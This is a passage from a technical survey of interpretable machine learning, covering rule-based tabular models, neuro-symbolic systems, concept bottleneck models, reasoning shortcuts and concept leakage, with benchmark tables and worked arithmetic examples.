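| Heart disease | 918 | 0.931 | 0.924 | 11 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.821 | 0.796 | 14 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.792 | 0.733 | 54 |
| Census income | 48,842 | 0.915 | 0.923 | 152 |
| Electricity | 38,474 | 0.882 | 0.967 | 99 |
| Forest cover type | 423,680 | 0.855 | 0.980 | 194 |
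| Bike rental | 17,379 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 299 |

TT-SPARSE scored higher than TabM on eight of the 28 data sets, tied on one and scored lower on 19, including all seven where the task was to predict a number. Seven of its eight wins came on data sets with 1,000 cases or fewer. Some of these wins are uncertain because the test sets are small. For example, the heart disease scores are based on about 184 patients, and the difference between the two models is within the reported error.

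Among the readable methods, TT-SPARSE had the best average rank on classification, and RuleFit was slightly ahead on regression. GOSDT's optimal trees were often much shorter but less accurate. On COMPAS, GOSDT reached an AUC of 0.677 with 13 literals.

Citing research on human readers, Soegeng and colleagues set 50 literals as the limit for a rule set that people can understand. Only eight of their 28 models are within this limit, and on those eight TT-SPARSE was never more than 0.02 behind TabM. It fell far behind on forest cover type and bike rental, where its rule sets also exceeded the limit, so it lost accuracy there without becoming readable.

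The choice of settings affects these figures. Soegeng and colleagues say they tuned each model on validation data, retrained it with five random seeds and scored it on a fixed test set. They report results for each model's "best Pareto-optimal configuration", meaning one that no other setting beats on both accuracy and length. It is unclear whether they used test results to choose it. If they did, the scores are somewhat too high. Length also varied between runs. The spread for the heart disease model was 15 literals, more than its reported length of 11, so retraining it may produce a much longer model.

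All three authors disclose that they are affiliated with Implicant, a company that uses TT-SPARSE in commercial products. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* did not include TT-SPARSE in its comparison, so it does not provide an independent test of the method.

### When a sum of rules stops being readable

A reader can work through the six lines of the heart disease model by hand, but a sum of a hundred rules is much harder to follow, even if every rule is short. If 30 of the hundred apply to a patient and each adds or subtracts a few tenths of a point, no single rule explains the result. To see what would change if the patient stopped smoking, a reader must find every rule that includes smoking, check its other conditions and add up the differences. Wang and colleagues found that a more complex RRL had many rules with small weights, which made it more accurate but less interpretable.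 They suggest reading the rules with large weights first, but many small weights can add up to more than a large one.

A long sum of rules can also predict perfectly without containing the rule that produced the data, so its individual rules may mean little. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* took up to 960 rules from 30 randomly grown trees and learned only their weights. This model averaged 72.2 macro-F1, more than any published gradient-based rule learner the paper tested. In another experiment, a known combination of conditions determined the true answer. FLARE predicted perfectly whether it searched for rules or kept random ones, but it recovered the exact combination in 90% of cases with the search and 42% without it.

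The full version of FLARE, with eight sets of 120 rules, averaged 77.7 macro-F1 on the 42 data sets. A version with about 33 rules averaged 74.0, only half a point above CART.

Rules with a single condition are an exception, because a reader can regroup them by feature. A hundred such rules about ten features amount to ten step-shaped curves, one per feature, which the reader can study separately. *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) builds a model entirely from such rules. It uses statistical tests to choose at most one low and one high cut-off for each numerical feature, then learns a weight for each resulting flag. In records of liver patients, it flagged bilirubin of at least 5.94 mg/dL. Of the patients with this flag, 58% had the most advanced stage of disease, compared with 35% overall.

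FlagGAM gives up some accuracy. On heart disease, its AUC was 0.880, compared with 0.895 for an explainable boosting machine, which here added up one flexible curve per feature, and 0.908 for the boosted-tree program XGBoost. When Zhao and Welsch removed values or added noise, FlagGAM lost less accuracy than the other models. By default, a missing value triggers no flag, so a patient without a bilirubin test gets the same score as one with an unremarkable result. Treating these patients alike is a poor assumption if doctors skip the test for a reason related to the disease.

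### Fuzzy rules and sparse features

Fuzzy rules avoid a hard step between false and true. A condition such as "temperature is high" can be 0.7 true, which provides a gradient for training. Traditional fuzzy networks make a rule for every combination of labels, so ten features with three labels each need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. *KANFIS* (Yong, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that adds up the degrees of truth for the separate features, so its size grows in proportion to the number of features. On spam detection, it was 93.9% accurate, compared with 91.8% for an ordinary neural network.

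However, adding degrees of truth changes what "and" means. One KANFIS rule for a power plant's output reads "if exhaust vacuum is low and ambient pressure is medium and humidity is high". Its strength is 2.96 times the first condition's degree of truth, plus 0.14 times the second's and 0.16 times the third's. If only the vacuum condition holds, the rule still has 91% of its full strength, whereas a reader who takes "and" literally would expect it not to apply at all.

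*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) starts from an ordinary neural network. A sparse autoencoder, described earlier, breaks the network's last hidden layer into simpler features, and the prediction is a weighted sum of these. For each feature, a separate program then looks for a short rule that describes the training cases in which that feature is most active. The model nearly matched or slightly exceeded the original network on all seven data sets, which is expected because it still uses most of that network to make its predictions.

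The rules only partly describe the features. In the census data, the rule for one feature is "female, aged 18 or under, working at most 24 hours a week", but it covers only 24% of the cases that strongly activate that feature. Some features that affect the prediction have no rule. A single decision also involves many features, averaging 19 on German credit and 115 on forest cover type. Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable, although they acknowledge that the rules are fitted afterwards and are not always complete. The network still makes the decision, and the rules are post-hoc explanations of its features.

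## Neural recognition followed by logical inference

The rules described so far use features that already mean something, such as age or smoking. A chest x-ray is stored as a grid of brightness values, and a rule such as "if pixel 40,213 is brighter than 0.6, predict pneumonia" explains nothing, because that pixel may show lung in one patient and rib in another. Sound recordings have the same problem, and single words in a text often mean little on their own. A neuro-symbolic predictor therefore applies its rules to named concepts, such as "lung opacity", that a neural network has recognised in the input.

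### Adding up the possible cases

The network is rarely certain about a concept, so it outputs probabilities. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the general form of the combined prediction:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p*(*c* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *c*, *K*)

Here *x* is the input, *y* the output, *K* the set of rules and *c* one possible combination of concepts. The network supplies the first factor and the rules supply the second, which is 1 or 0 if the rules fully determine *y* from *c*.

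Suppose a hospital refers a patient if the x-ray shows an opacity or the notes report a fever. For one patient, the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to opacity and 0.2 to fever, and the system treats the two as independent.

| Opacity | Fever | Probability | Refer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | yes |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | yes |
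| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | no |

The first three rows add up to 0.92, which is also 1 − 0.1 × 0.8.

Developers can also use the formula to train the network. Raising the opacity probability by 0.01 raises the referral probability by 0.008, because opacity changes the result only when there is no fever. Raising the fever probability by 0.01 adds only 0.001. If the records show that doctors referred this patient, training therefore pushes the opacity probability up more strongly than the fever probability. The network can learn from referrals without anyone labelling x-rays for opacity, but its "opacity" probability may then respond to something other than opacities.

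Independence is convenient to assume but may be false. Without it, the two probabilities only place the answer between 0.90, if every case with fever also has an opacity, and 1.00, if the two overlap as little as possible. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) show that the assumption also prevents a system from representing some kinds of uncertainty. If exactly one of two images shows a 1 but the network cannot determine which, it should give each possibility 50%. Treating the images as independent, each with a 0.5 probability of showing a 1, would also give 25% to "both" and 25% to "neither", which are impossible.

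### Rules written in advance

In DeepProbLog, a programmer writes the rules in a logic programming language, and neural networks supply the probabilities of some of the facts. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) tested it on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. The program contained the definition of addition, so the network only had to learn to recognise digits. DeepProbLog learned faster and scored higher than an ordinary image network that chose among the 19 possible sums. After training on single digits, it could add three-digit numbers with a small change to the program, which the ordinary network could not do. *Using DeepProbLog to perform Complex Event Processing on an Audio Stream* (2021) shows that the same design works on sound.

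Recognition errors accumulate even when the rules are correct. Adding two 15-digit numbers requires reading 30 digits. A network that reads each digit correctly 99.1% of the time, with independent errors, reads all 30 correctly only 76% of the time. In a comparison by van Krieken and colleagues, the systems that finished this task got between 73% and 79% of the sums right.

Inference can also be slow. With *k* yes-or-no concepts, the formula has 2<sup>*k*</sup> terms, and 30 digits have 10³⁰ combinations. DeepProbLog compiles the rules into a circuit that avoids repeated work, much as 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 replaces the four rows of the referral table. For some rules, even the circuit is too large. The system Scallop timed out on the 15-digit sums. Van Krieken and colleagues propose a method that samples combinations of concepts instead of adding them all up, and it doesn't assume that concepts are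 independent overall. They tested it on finding the easiest route across a 30-by-30 grid, where the network estimates how hard each square is to cross and a standard route-finding algorithm replaces the rules. Its route was optimal on 97.4% of maps, versus 93.7% for the best earlier method.

Other systems use the same rules differently. The semantic loss turns them into a penalty during training:

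penalty = −ln(total probability of the concept combinations that give the correct output)

The penalty is −ln 0.92, or 0.08, if doctors referred the patient above, and −ln 0.08, or 2.53, if they did not. After training, the network predicts the output directly, without using the rules. This makes prediction fast, but the network can detect an opacity and still output "do not refer". *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) notes that the semantic loss is also restricted to propositional logic, meaning statements about a fixed list of facts, while DeepProbLog's rules can contain variables, such as "any two images".

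Logic Tensor Networks replace probabilities with degrees of truth. Their usual version of "*a* or *b*" is *a* + *b* − *ab*, which also gives 0.92 for the patient. But it gives "opacity or opacity" a value of 0.99, even though "opacity" alone means the same thing and has a value of 0.9. Two ways of writing the same rule can therefore train the network differently. Abductive learning works backwards from the correct output. If the network outputs "opacity" and "no fever" but doctors did not refer the patient, abductive learning changes "opacity" to "no opacity" and trains the network on the corrected label.

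Marconato and colleagues compare what the four designs guarantee:

| Design | What produces the final output | Can the output break the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | The rules, applied to all concept probabilities | No |
| Abductive learning | The rules, applied to the predicted concepts | No |
| Logic Tensor Networks | The rules, applied to the most probable concepts | Yes, if those concepts conflict with the rules |
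| Semantic loss | The network alone | Yes |

The guarantee is only that conclusions follow from the rules, so they can still be wrong. If the network misses an opacity in a patient without a fever, DeepProbLog will apply the rule correctly and still not refer the patient.

### Learning from labelled concepts

Often nobody can write the rules in advance, but experts can label the concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts the concepts from the input, then predicts the output from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) build one by giving a layer of an ordinary network one unit per concept and training each unit to match that concept's label.

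They tried three ways of training the two parts. In the independent version, the second part learns from the true concepts. In the sequential version, it learns from the first part's predictions. The joint version trains both parts together to minimise

output error + λ × concept error

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. One task was to grade knee arthritis from 0 to 3 on about 36,000 x-rays, using ten findings such as bone spurs. The other was to recognise 200 bird species in about 12,000 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The x-ray column shows the root mean square error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily than small ones.

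| Model | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential version matched the standard network with a quarter of the data. This task suits the design unusually well, because radiologists use the same findings to assign the grade. On the birds, the best bottleneck had an error rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's. When the researchers pasted each species onto a new kind of background after training, the joint bottleneck model misidentified 48.2% of birds and the standard network 62.7%, probably because the standard network had relied more on the background.

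The second part of a bottleneck model can still be unreadable. In the x-ray model, it was a small three-layer network. A radiologist could see the predicted findings and change them to test the effect, but could not read how the network combined them. A simple weighted sum was about as accurate, though correcting the findings improved its predictions less.

### Correcting a wrong concept

A person who disagrees with a predicted concept can replace it and let the second part recalculate the output. If a doctor sees no opacity on the invented patient's x-ray, the doctor can set the probability of opacity to 0, and the referral probability falls from 0.92 to 0.20. In a simulation by Koh and colleagues, replacing two of the ten predicted x-ray findings with a radiologist's recorded values cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When joint training gave the concepts very little weight, replacing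 them with correct values made the predictions slightly worse.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested corrections on computer-drawn robots of two types, distinguished by their body parts. The researchers wrote the rule that determined each robot's type, so they knew which concepts mattered. A black-box network was 88% accurate. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary concept bottleneck model when a corrector checks its concepts, starting with those most likely to change the prediction.

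| Concepts | Corrector | No checks | Up to one concept | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete list | Always right | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Complete list | Simulated expert, 80% right | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| Complete list | Language model, about 80% right | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.6% |
| Incomplete list | Always right | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Labelled by CLIP | Always right | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
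| Chosen by a language model | Always right | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.1% |

With a complete list and a perfect corrector, checking one concept was enough to beat the black box. The simulated expert helped less, and having it check every concept was worse than having it check one, presumably because it also changed concepts that the model had predicted correctly. The language model was about as accurate as the expert overall, but it did no better than guessing on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

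The incomplete list left out some foot shapes because the annotators had not seen them. These shapes appeared on 40% of the test robots. Corrections cannot supply a concept that is not on the list, so even after every correction, the model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

Real users correct far less than these simulations assume. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 people. In one, participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they distinguished two species of sparrow by features such as a striped chest. The researchers chose the examples so that the model was right on 80% of them.

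| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

The differences among the three kinds of support were not statistically significant in either experiment. About a third of those who could change concepts never did. In the sparrow task, participants changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. Those who made at least one change were 86% accurate on sparrows, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues doubt that care explains the whole difference, because leaving out the inactive participants did not improve the email results. The email concepts were also more subjective, however, so care may have helped less there.

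### The price of concept labels

Labelling ten concepts takes about ten times as many judgements as labelling one output, so few suitable data sets exist. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept-based models and found that 72 used the same collection of bird photographs. Bogani and colleagues point out that the collection's concept labels apply to whole species. A sparrow photographed from behind may therefore still have the label "striped breast".

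Developers increasingly use language models to propose concepts and vision-language models, which relate images to text, to label them. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found that these labels can differ considerably from experts' labels, depending on the task. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) shows, in a test on computer-generated images of simple shapes, that a model can predict the output well but the concepts poorly. LF-CBM, a model with automatic labels, had an F1 score of 0.96 for the output but only 0.57 for the concepts. An ordinary bottleneck model given 0.71% of the concept labels scored 0.94 for the output and 0.77 for the concepts. When people need to rely on the concepts, a few expert labels may therefore be more useful than many automatic ones.

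The robot experiments support the same conclusion. With automatic concepts, even perfect corrections reduced the ordinary model's accuracy by up to 18 points. Its second part had learned to use extra information in the concept scores (concept leakage), and replacing a score with a yes or no removes that information.

Skirzyński and colleagues also count some systems built on language models as concept bottleneck models. A developer writes a list of questions, the language model picks an answer to each one, and a rule converts those answers into a decision. Such a system needs no concept-specific training, but someone still has to check the language model's answers.

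The extra labels can help when a decision depends on many conditions. Skirzyński and colleagues tested models on checking completed Sudoku boards, which must satisfy 27 constraints, with uncertain boards left to a person. At a target accuracy of 99%, the black box could classify 2.6% of boards without help, and the concept bottleneck model 79.8%. Small recognition errors add up here, as they do in the 15-digit sums. On blurrier images, each constraint detector was only a few points less accurate, but the concept bottleneck model could classify 58.8% of boards without help.

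### Learning the rules over concepts

A third group of systems learns logical rules from the concepts instead of being given them. Logic Explained Networks, developed by Ciravegna and colleagues, take concept scores as inputs, and training encourages them to use only a few. The method then describes the network's behaviour on the training cases with rules that join conditions with "and", and links these rules with "or". The network still makes the predictions, so the rules may not match its predictions exactly.

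The Deep Concept Reasoner makes its predictions with the rules themselves. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) illustrate it in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* with a banana and the concepts "soft", "round" and "yellow". Each concept has a score between 0 and 1 and an embedding, a list of numbers that can carry more information than the score. One small network uses the embeddings to determine which concepts are relevant, and another uses them to determine whether each should be present or absent. Together they produce the rule "not round and yellow" for the banana. The system then applies this rule to the scores, taking the lowest value for "and". If "round" is 0.3 and "yellow" is 0.8, "not round" is 0.7, so the result is 0.7.

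The Deep Concept Reasoner added two digits with 97.4% accuracy without being given the rules of addition. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, which were given the rules, reached 97.2% and 98.0%. The Deep Concept Reasoner also found sensible rules, such as "the sum is 17 if the digits are 9 and 8, or 8 and 9". On the hardest tasks, its AUC was up to 25% higher than that of interpretable models that used only the concept scores.

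Much of that advantage probably comes from the embeddings, which also make the system harder to understand. It writes a new rule for each case, so two patients with identical concept scores could get different rules, one requiring only an opacity and the other an opacity and a fever. Each rule shows how the system combined the concepts, but not why it chose that rule. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the system's overall behaviour is not directly readable. They can join the rules from all training cases into one formula, but the formula only approximates the system. *CLMN* (2025), which applies a similar rule layer to text, expects the rules alone to predict poorly because they do not make full use of the text's features.

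### What the logical trace covers

For the invented patient, the trace contains two concept probabilities and a referral rule. A doctor can see from it that the opacity accounts for most of the result, and can judge whether the rule makes medical sense. The trace doesn't show why the network gave opacity a probability of 0.9. The network may have responded to diseased tissue, an old scar or a marker on the film. Manhaeve and colleagues write that the neural and logical sides of DeepProbLog each treat "the other as a black box".

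A doctor can check a concept the network has recognized, such as an opacity, by looking at the x-ray, which is easier than checking a diagnosis given without reasons. This works for concepts people can easily see, such as an opacity or a red traffic light, but not for those the user can judge no better than the network. A network trained with the semantic loss leaves even less to check, because its final output does not come from the rules.

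Developers can make up for an incomplete concept list by connecting the input directly to the output, but Koh and colleagues warn that this makes corrections less effective. If a doctor changes "opacity" to "no opacity", the same pale patch may still affect the output through the direct connection, and the patient's referral score may barely change.

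## When concepts do not mean what their names say

A network that learns its concepts only from the final outputs can get every output right with the wrong concepts. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. If a hospital's system has learned one, a doctor who reads "opacity" in its trace can't assume the network responded to an opacity. Concept leakage is a separate fault, in which the yes-or-no concepts may be right but their scores carry extra information about the answer.

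### Right answers from wrong concepts

Suppose a system learns to add handwritten digits from two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The program already contains the rules of addition, and the training data give the sums but don't label the digit in each image. The network can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both training sums right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. It would then add 4 and 2 and get 7.

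There are ten ways to read 4 and 5 so that they add up to 9, and six ways to read 3 and 2 so that they add up to 5. Only one of the 60 possible combinations is correct.

Marconato and colleagues give an example in which the error is more dangerous. A car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still makes the car stop, although its explanation is false. The error matters if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency if nobody is on the road. When a pedestrian steps out, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on.

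### Counting the shortcuts

Let *g* be the concepts that are really present in an input, α(*g*) the concepts that the network reports, and β the rules that turn concepts into an output. The mapping α is a reasoning shortcut if

β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every combination *g* in the training data,

but α(*g*) differs from *g* for at least one possible combination. The car example is small enough to count by hand.

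| Really present | Correct action | Reports that lead to the same action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Go | Nothing |
| Pedestrian | Stop | Pedestrian, red light, or both |
| Red light | Stop | Pedestrian, red light, or both |
| Both | Stop | Pedestrian, red light, or both |

The network's report can vary independently in each row, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings always produce the correct action. One is right and the other 26 are shortcuts. In general, *M* combinations of concepts that lead to the same output multiply the count by *M*<sup>*M*</sup>, so ten such combinations allow ten billion mappings.

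### Four causes

The number of shortcuts depends on four things, which Marconato and colleagues identify from its formula. One is the rules. The car has 26 shortcuts because three of the four combinations lead to "stop". If the rules gave each combination a different action, only the correct mapping would fit.

The coverage of the training data also matters. In the addition example, including 5 + 5 = 10 in the training data forces the network to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well, which leaves six possible readings. Including 5 + 3 = 8 as well fixes 3, and therefore 2, which leaves only one. Better coverage doesn't always help, though, since the count of 27 for the car already assumes that the training data contain all four combinations.

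If the loss, the quantity that training minimises, measures only errors in the final output, all 60 readings of the digits score equally well. An extra term in the loss can penalise some of the wrong readings.

The last cause is the class of networks that training can choose from. If a network receives an image of the whole street, a pedestrian can affect its "red light" output. Suppose instead that one detector receives only the part of the image where a pedestrian might be, and another receives only the traffic light. When there is a pedestrian but no red light, only the pedestrian detector can make the car stop, so it must respond to the pedestrian. The same reasoning applies to the red light detector. This reduces the 27 mappings to one. But someone has to mark the right parts of each image, or a separate program has to find them, and that program introduces its own errors.

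### When outputs are enough to learn the concepts

More data of the same kind cannot remove a shortcut. If the rules give the same output for several combinations of concepts, a flexible enough network can learn the wrong concepts and still perfectly fit even an infinite, error-free data set. Marconato and colleagues review a related theorem showing that the concept error can be arbitrarily large even when the output error is zero.

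If the count of shortcuts is zero, any network that fits the outputs perfectly has provably learned the correct concepts, under three conditions. Each input must have one definite set of concepts, each set of concepts must determine one output, and dividing probability between concepts that lead to different outputs must make the system less confident in its answer. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss satisfy the third condition. Without it, a network could fit the data by mixing several sets of concepts, even if no single wrong mapping fit the data.

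Rules that are ambiguous in general can be safe for a more restricted network. Suppose the same network reads each image separately, and the training data include pairs of identical digits. The sums of these pairs, from 0 + 0 = 0 to 9 + 9 = 18, are all different, so each sum identifies its digit, and full digit addition has no shortcuts for this kind of network. The rule "exactly one of the two images is a 1" does have a shortcut. Two 0s and two 1s give the same answer, so the network can swap 0 and 1 everywhere.

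Ordinary testing does not reveal a shortcut, because a faulty model and a correct one give the same outputs on every case that resembles the training data. A shortcut therefore does little harm if the rules and the mix of cases never change and people need only the outputs. It matters once someone reads the explanation, changes the rules or reuses the concepts elsewhere.

Training several networks to high accuracy and comparing their concepts can reveal shortcuts without concept labels. If the networks assign different concepts to the same case, at least one is wrong. Agreement doesn't show that they are right, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

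### Checking the rules before training

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat the meaning of each concept as an unknown and the training examples as constraints. If exactly one assignment of meanings satisfies the constraints, the task has no shortcuts. In one of their examples, the system must assign a different value to each of the digits 0 to 3 so that 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3 hold. Eight assignments satisfy these constraints. Telling the system which image shows a 0 also determines the 3 and leaves two assignments, and then identifying the 1 leaves one.

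Takemura and colleagues prove that, when each concept has a different reading, the rules can guarantee the intended readings only if swapping any two concepts would break a rule. Their counterexample shows that this condition isn't sufficient. It uses arithmetic that wraps around after 2, and a traffic light with three phases works the same way. Suppose the only rule is that the phases repeat in the order green, amber, red. Swapping any two phases reverses the order and breaks the rule, but the network can read green as amber, amber as red and red as green without breaking it. Shifting the phases the other way also fits the rule, so a check that tested only swaps would miss two wrong readings.

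Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, as is checking an extracted rule for every input of a ReLU network. Even so, a logic solver took about half a second or less to check for shortcuts on eight benchmark tasks. On BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images with 21 concepts, the solver stopped at its limit of 10,000 alternative solutions. Takemura and colleagues described the driving task with only a few artificial scenes, so the full training data might exclude many of these solutions. Their repair program had to fix the meaning of all 21 concepts, one at a time, to remove the shortcuts.

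### How large the gap can be

van Krieken and colleagues measured both outputs and concepts on three tasks. MNIST-Half uses sums of the digits 0 to 4, but trains on only a few combinations. MNIST-EvenOdd trains on pairs in which both digits are even or both are odd. The driving task is to predict which actions a car may take in the BDD-OIA images. The driving scores are macro-F1, and the others are accuracy.

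| Task | System | Outputs | Concepts | Outputs on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | DeepProbLog | 98.2% | 42.8% | 5.8% |
| MNIST-Half | Semantic loss | 99.6% | 42.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 70.8% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Semantic loss | 97.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 63.7 | 10.4 | – |

The training sums in MNIST-Half are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, and three sets of digit labels satisfy them. The first two sums determine the labels for 0 and 1. The network can label a 2 as 2, 3 or 4, and that choice determines its labels for 3 and 4. Both wrong solutions get 0 and 1 right and the other three digits wrong, which would explain a concept accuracy of about 43%. The network's sums are almost all correct for the digit pairs used in training, but its accuracy falls on new pairs.

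Researchers designed the two digit tasks so that the outputs could not determine the concepts, so these results don't show how common shortcuts are in practice. The driving data are real, but the concept score of 10.4 may not be entirely due to shortcuts, because some of the concepts may be rare or hard to see.

### Labels, extra tasks and reconstruction

The remedies differ in how many wrong solutions they exclude and how much effort they require. The table shows several of them applied to the addition example with 60 possible readings.

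| Added to the two training sums | Readings that still fit |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing the images from the digits | 36 |
| Predicting whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| A label for the digit 4 | 6 |
| Predicting the product | 4 |
| Predicting both the product and which digit is larger | 1 |

Reconstruction requires the system to redraw each image from the digit it has read. This penalises the system for reading two different digits as the same one, but not for swapping them. The method needs a second network to draw the images, but no labels. Drawing a whole street from a list such as "pedestrian, green light" is much harder, so Marconato and colleagues consider the method impractical for dashcam images.

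Training on several tasks at once requires extra outputs that rule out the wrong readings. Sums and products together are not enough, because swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither, although Marconato and colleagues write that they leave only the correct reading. Comparing the digits excludes both swaps.

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but a flexible network may learn the labelled combinations of concepts and still get others wrong. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination, which is about two million for 21 yes-or-no concepts.

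### Prototypes

A few labels can achieve more if the network has to compare every new image with them. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, the network turns each image into a list of numbers, as a point in space. The average position of a concept's labelled examples is its prototype. The closer a new image is to a prototype, the more probable that concept becomes:

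*p*(*c* | *x*) = e<sup>−*d*(*c*)</sup> / Σ<sub>*c*′</sub> e<sup>−*d*(*c*′)</sup>

where *d*(*c*) is the squared distance from the image to the prototype for *c*. If an image has a squared distance of 1 to the prototype for 4 and 3 to the prototype for 9, and these are the only options, its probability of being a 4 is 0.88.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared this with other remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. The table gives F1 scores for the concepts. "Spreading" rewards the network for using all ten digits about equally often.

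| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Spreading | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| All three together | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Ten labelled images were enough with prototypes. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia instead pretrained ordinary networks on the same images plus more than 150 altered copies, these three systems scored only 0.39 to 0.55. An ordinary network can drift away from what it learned from the labels once training on the sums begins.

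In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) combine prototypes with a search through the concept combinations that fit each output. Their system read 96% of the digits in MNIST-EvenOdd correctly, including when it had one labelled image per digit. An earlier search method without prototypes read 27% correctly.

Prototypes helped much less with driving. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 21 concepts in 126 images, which takes 2,646 judgements, and DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 0.08 to 0.16. Both figures varied by more than 0.1 between runs, so the gain is uncertain. The method assumes that examples of a concept lie close together in the network's representation space. This suits handwritten 4s, which look alike, better than pedestrians in street scenes, who vary in size, position and background. Prototypes also need examples of nearly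 every concept. On a task with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog's concept score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 0.42 when two had none.

### Models that report their uncertainty

If no practical remedy removes every shortcut, a system can still show which concepts it has not been able to determine. BEARS, an ensemble method that Marconato and colleagues describe, trains several networks, usually five to ten, to find different solutions. One network might report pedestrians as red lights, and another might report red lights as pedestrians. For a scene with a pedestrian, the average probability of each concept is then about 50%, while all the networks predict that the car should stop. The user can see from this that the system is certain the car should stop but uncertain which concept is the reason.

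The neuro-symbolic diffusion model of van Krieken and colleagues does this with one network. It starts with every concept hidden and reveals them in steps, taking those already revealed into account in each new prediction. If it first reveals "red light", it can then make "pedestrian" less likely. Repeating the process gives a range of concept combinations that all fit.

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On the driving data, it was 39% for DeepProbLog's concepts, 16% for BEARS and 19% for diffusion. Concept scores rose from 10.4 with DeepProbLog to 19.3 with BEARS and 18.5 with diffusion, while action scores fell slightly, from 63.7 to 60.8 and 61.7. The concepts were still poor, but the models were less confident about them. On MNIST-Half, the best-calibrated version of the diffusion model reduced calibration error from 69% to 5% and raised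 concept accuracy from 43% to 71%.

Better uncertainty estimates also reduce the amount of labelling needed, because people can label the concepts with the most uncertain predictions. This doesn't work with an ordinary neuro-symbolic predictor, which often assigns high confidence to wrong concepts.

### When the system also learns its rules

All these results assume that people supply correct rules. A system that also learns the rules can make two mistakes that cancel out. It might report "no opacity" whenever there is an opacity and learn the rule "refer if there is no opacity". Marconato and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut. Renaming the concept would fix this example, but not a system that has merged two concepts into one. Concept labels help less when the rules are learned than when they are fixed, because a network can learn the right concepts and still combine them by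 the wrong rule.

### Concept leakage

Leakage can occur even when people have labelled every concept. A concept score can be any number between 0 and 1, so it can hold more information than a yes or no. When a model is trained to predict the concepts and the output together, it can lower the output error by storing other useful information in the scores.

Suppose doctors refer patients who have both an opacity and an enlarged heart, but the model's only concept is "opacity". It might learn these scores:

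| Opacity | Enlarged heart | Opacity score | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.6 | no |
| no | yes or no | 0.1 | no |

The second part of the model refers anyone with a score above 0.75. If a score above 0.5 counts as "opacity", every concept prediction and every referral is correct, so a concept accuracy of 100% does not rule out leakage. The explanation "referred because of an opacity" leaves out the heart, which determined which of the patients with an opacity were referred.

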